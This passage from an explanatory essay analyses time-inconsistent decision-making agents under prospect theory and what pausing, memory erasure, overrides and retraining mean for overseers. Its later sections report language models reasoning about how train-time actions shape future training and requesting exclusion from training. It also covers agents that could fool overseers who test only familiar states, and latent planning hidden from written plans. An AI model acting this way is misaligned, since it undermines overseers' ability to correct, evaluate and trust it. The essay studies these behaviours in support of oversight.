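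Designers can also build agents that learn when to use a trained policy and when to use a planner. *When to Plan* (2026) describes such agents. In three of five tasks, the agent split its actions almost equally between the two, which the paper takes as a sign that it had learned to tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones. If such an agent's planner applied CPT from the current state, the agent could keep to its first plan in familiar states and act naively elsewhere. An overseer who tested it only in familiar states would misclassify it.

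### Which interventions change the type?

Some interventions change how the agent evaluates its options, while others only interrupt it. The table starts with a precommitted agent that has reached B intending to gamble:

| Intervention | Action at B | Effect on type |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume with the same inputs | gambles | none |
| Force the 3000 once | takes 3000 this time only | none |
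| Add a planner that computes CPT from A | gambles | none |
| Delete that planner's record of A | takes 3000 | precommitted to a new plan made at B |
| Add a planner that computes CPT from B | takes 3000 | becomes naive |
| Retrain using only returns from episodes that reach B | can learn to take 3000 | naive, then sophisticated if the choice at A adjusts |

The last row says "can learn" because the policy may be stuck at the local maximum described earlier.

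Pausing an agent is harmless only if it resumes with the same inputs. If its clock keeps running, it may act as though it were later in the episode. An agent that replans occasionally could also replan because it was interrupted. In Barberis's casino, a pause at $30 could then make it abandon its plan and stop when it would otherwise have placed all five bets, even though the pause doesn't change how it evaluates its options.

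A network that keeps running during a pause may use the time to plan. When Bush and colleagues held their Sokoban agent still for the first five steps, the network got 15 extra rounds of computation, and its internal plans became better predictions of what it later did. An overseer can prevent this by saving the network's internal state and stopping the computation.

Clearing an agent's memory can change its behaviour without changing its type. If an overseer resets the accumulated reward in the earlier betting example, the agent declines a bet it would have accepted. Its policy is the same, so restoring the correct total restores the original choice.

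Erasing memory can also make an agent less capable if its network plans internally. Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the stored values in the 59 channels that held their agent's plans, then let the network recompute them from the current observation. This reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Part of the gap comes from the number of channels cleared, but clearing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

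Overrides have a different effect if they happen during training, because the learner treats the overseer as part of the environment. Suppose the overseer sometimes replaces the gamble at B with the 3000. Among deterministic plans, entering is better than taking the 800 until the overseer does this on about 88% of visits, above which taking the 800 is best. The agent would then look sophisticated, but it is still precommitted, and it is anticipating the overseer's choice at B instead of its own.

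### Which type is preferable?

Lesmana and Pun's main argument for sophisticated agents is that such agents keep to their plans when they re-evaluate them. They add that people often lack a reliable way to commit themselves, and that precommitted plans are hard to find. These last two points matter little for a policy that a designer trains on whole-episode returns and then freezes.

In a footnote, they also limit their robustness claim to the agent's own sources of time inconsistency, excluding external risk and uncertainty. A sophisticated plan therefore doesn't protect an agent whose probability estimates are wrong.

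Machina's 1989 paper defends the opposite view with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child asks for another toss, arguing that the mother still has that preference. The mother refuses because the child has already had a fair chance. The best randomised CPT plan at A has the same structure, because an agent that re-evaluated after drawing the 800 would also want another draw.

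The philosopher Edward McClennen defended agents that keep to their plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and called them resolute. A resolute agent can carry out plans that a sophisticated agent has to reject or give something up to secure. In the two-decision example, this is an advantage when evaluated from A, but not when evaluated afresh at B.

When an agent acts for a person, its designer has to choose which of the person's evaluations it should follow. A person with these CPT preferences would ask the agent at A to enter and gamble, but at B they would ask for the 3000. A naive agent does what the person wants at each step, but it ends up carrying out the plan they ranked last at A. Lepel and Barakat assume that the designer knows the person's value and weighting functions, for instance from surveys, but those functions don't determine when the agent should apply them.

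A designer should therefore settle this with the person before training. The precommitted plan is better if the person wants their first instruction to stand, and the sophisticated plan is better if they want to be free to change it at B, because that plan doesn't enter based on an intention the person will later withdraw. The naive agent is harder to justify, and Lesmana and Pun note that policies of this kind generally lack theoretical guarantees.

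### How relevant is this to language models?

A language model doesn't acquire time-inconsistent preferences just because its training method borrows from prospect theory. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. It uses a value function with a reference point and can weight desirable and undesirable responses differently. But it lacks the probability weighting that caused the reversal at B. For a fixed reference point, its objective is an average of values, like an expected utility.

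Methods that score the tail of whole trajectories come closer. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that maximises the CVaR of its whole-episode reward but must learn that reward from human comparisons. Every episode begins in the same state, where the agent chooses a threshold as in the threshold method described earlier, so it is precommitted within an episode. Between episodes, it updates its reward estimates and makes a new plan.

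The human feedback in their setting may include labels that an adversary has flipped. CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of episodes, so an error about one of them can count up to 1/α times as much as in an ordinary mean. When α falls from 1 to 0.1, the term in their error bound due to flipped labels grows tenfold, while the leading term due to ordinary sampling grows about threefold. An overseer of such an agent should therefore take particular care with feedback on bad episodes. Their guarantees don't apply directly to large language models, because they assume rewards that are linear in known features, and either known transition probabilities or a finite table of states and actions.

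Language models can also plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this in Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always chose "a". When they suppressed the features representing the planned word, the correct "an" became less likely.

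In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that it shaped the words leading up to it. Earlier researchers had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the Qwen-3 models whose features Hanna and Ameisen analysed are all small by current standards, so these results don't set a limit for newer models. The results do mean that an overseer can't assume a model's written plan is its only plan, but they provide no evidence about how a model weights probabilities.

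A recent finding looks more like sophistication. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report for the safety organisation Apollo Research that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its current actions could influence later training. For example, it considers that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and their best guess is that it developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. In their examples, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* lists similar cases from OpenAI's own training, including requests to exclude an output from training or to give it a negative reward.

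Like a sophisticated agent, these models consider later behaviour when choosing an action. But a sophisticated CPT agent plans around the choices it predicts it will make later in the same episode, while these models consider how training could change the behaviour of later versions. Neither report shows that a model weights probabilities as prospect theory describes, or that it reverses its own plans. For an overseer, the closest parallel is the agent that pays to fix its action at B, since both may try to restrict future behaviour that the overseer wants to be able to change.
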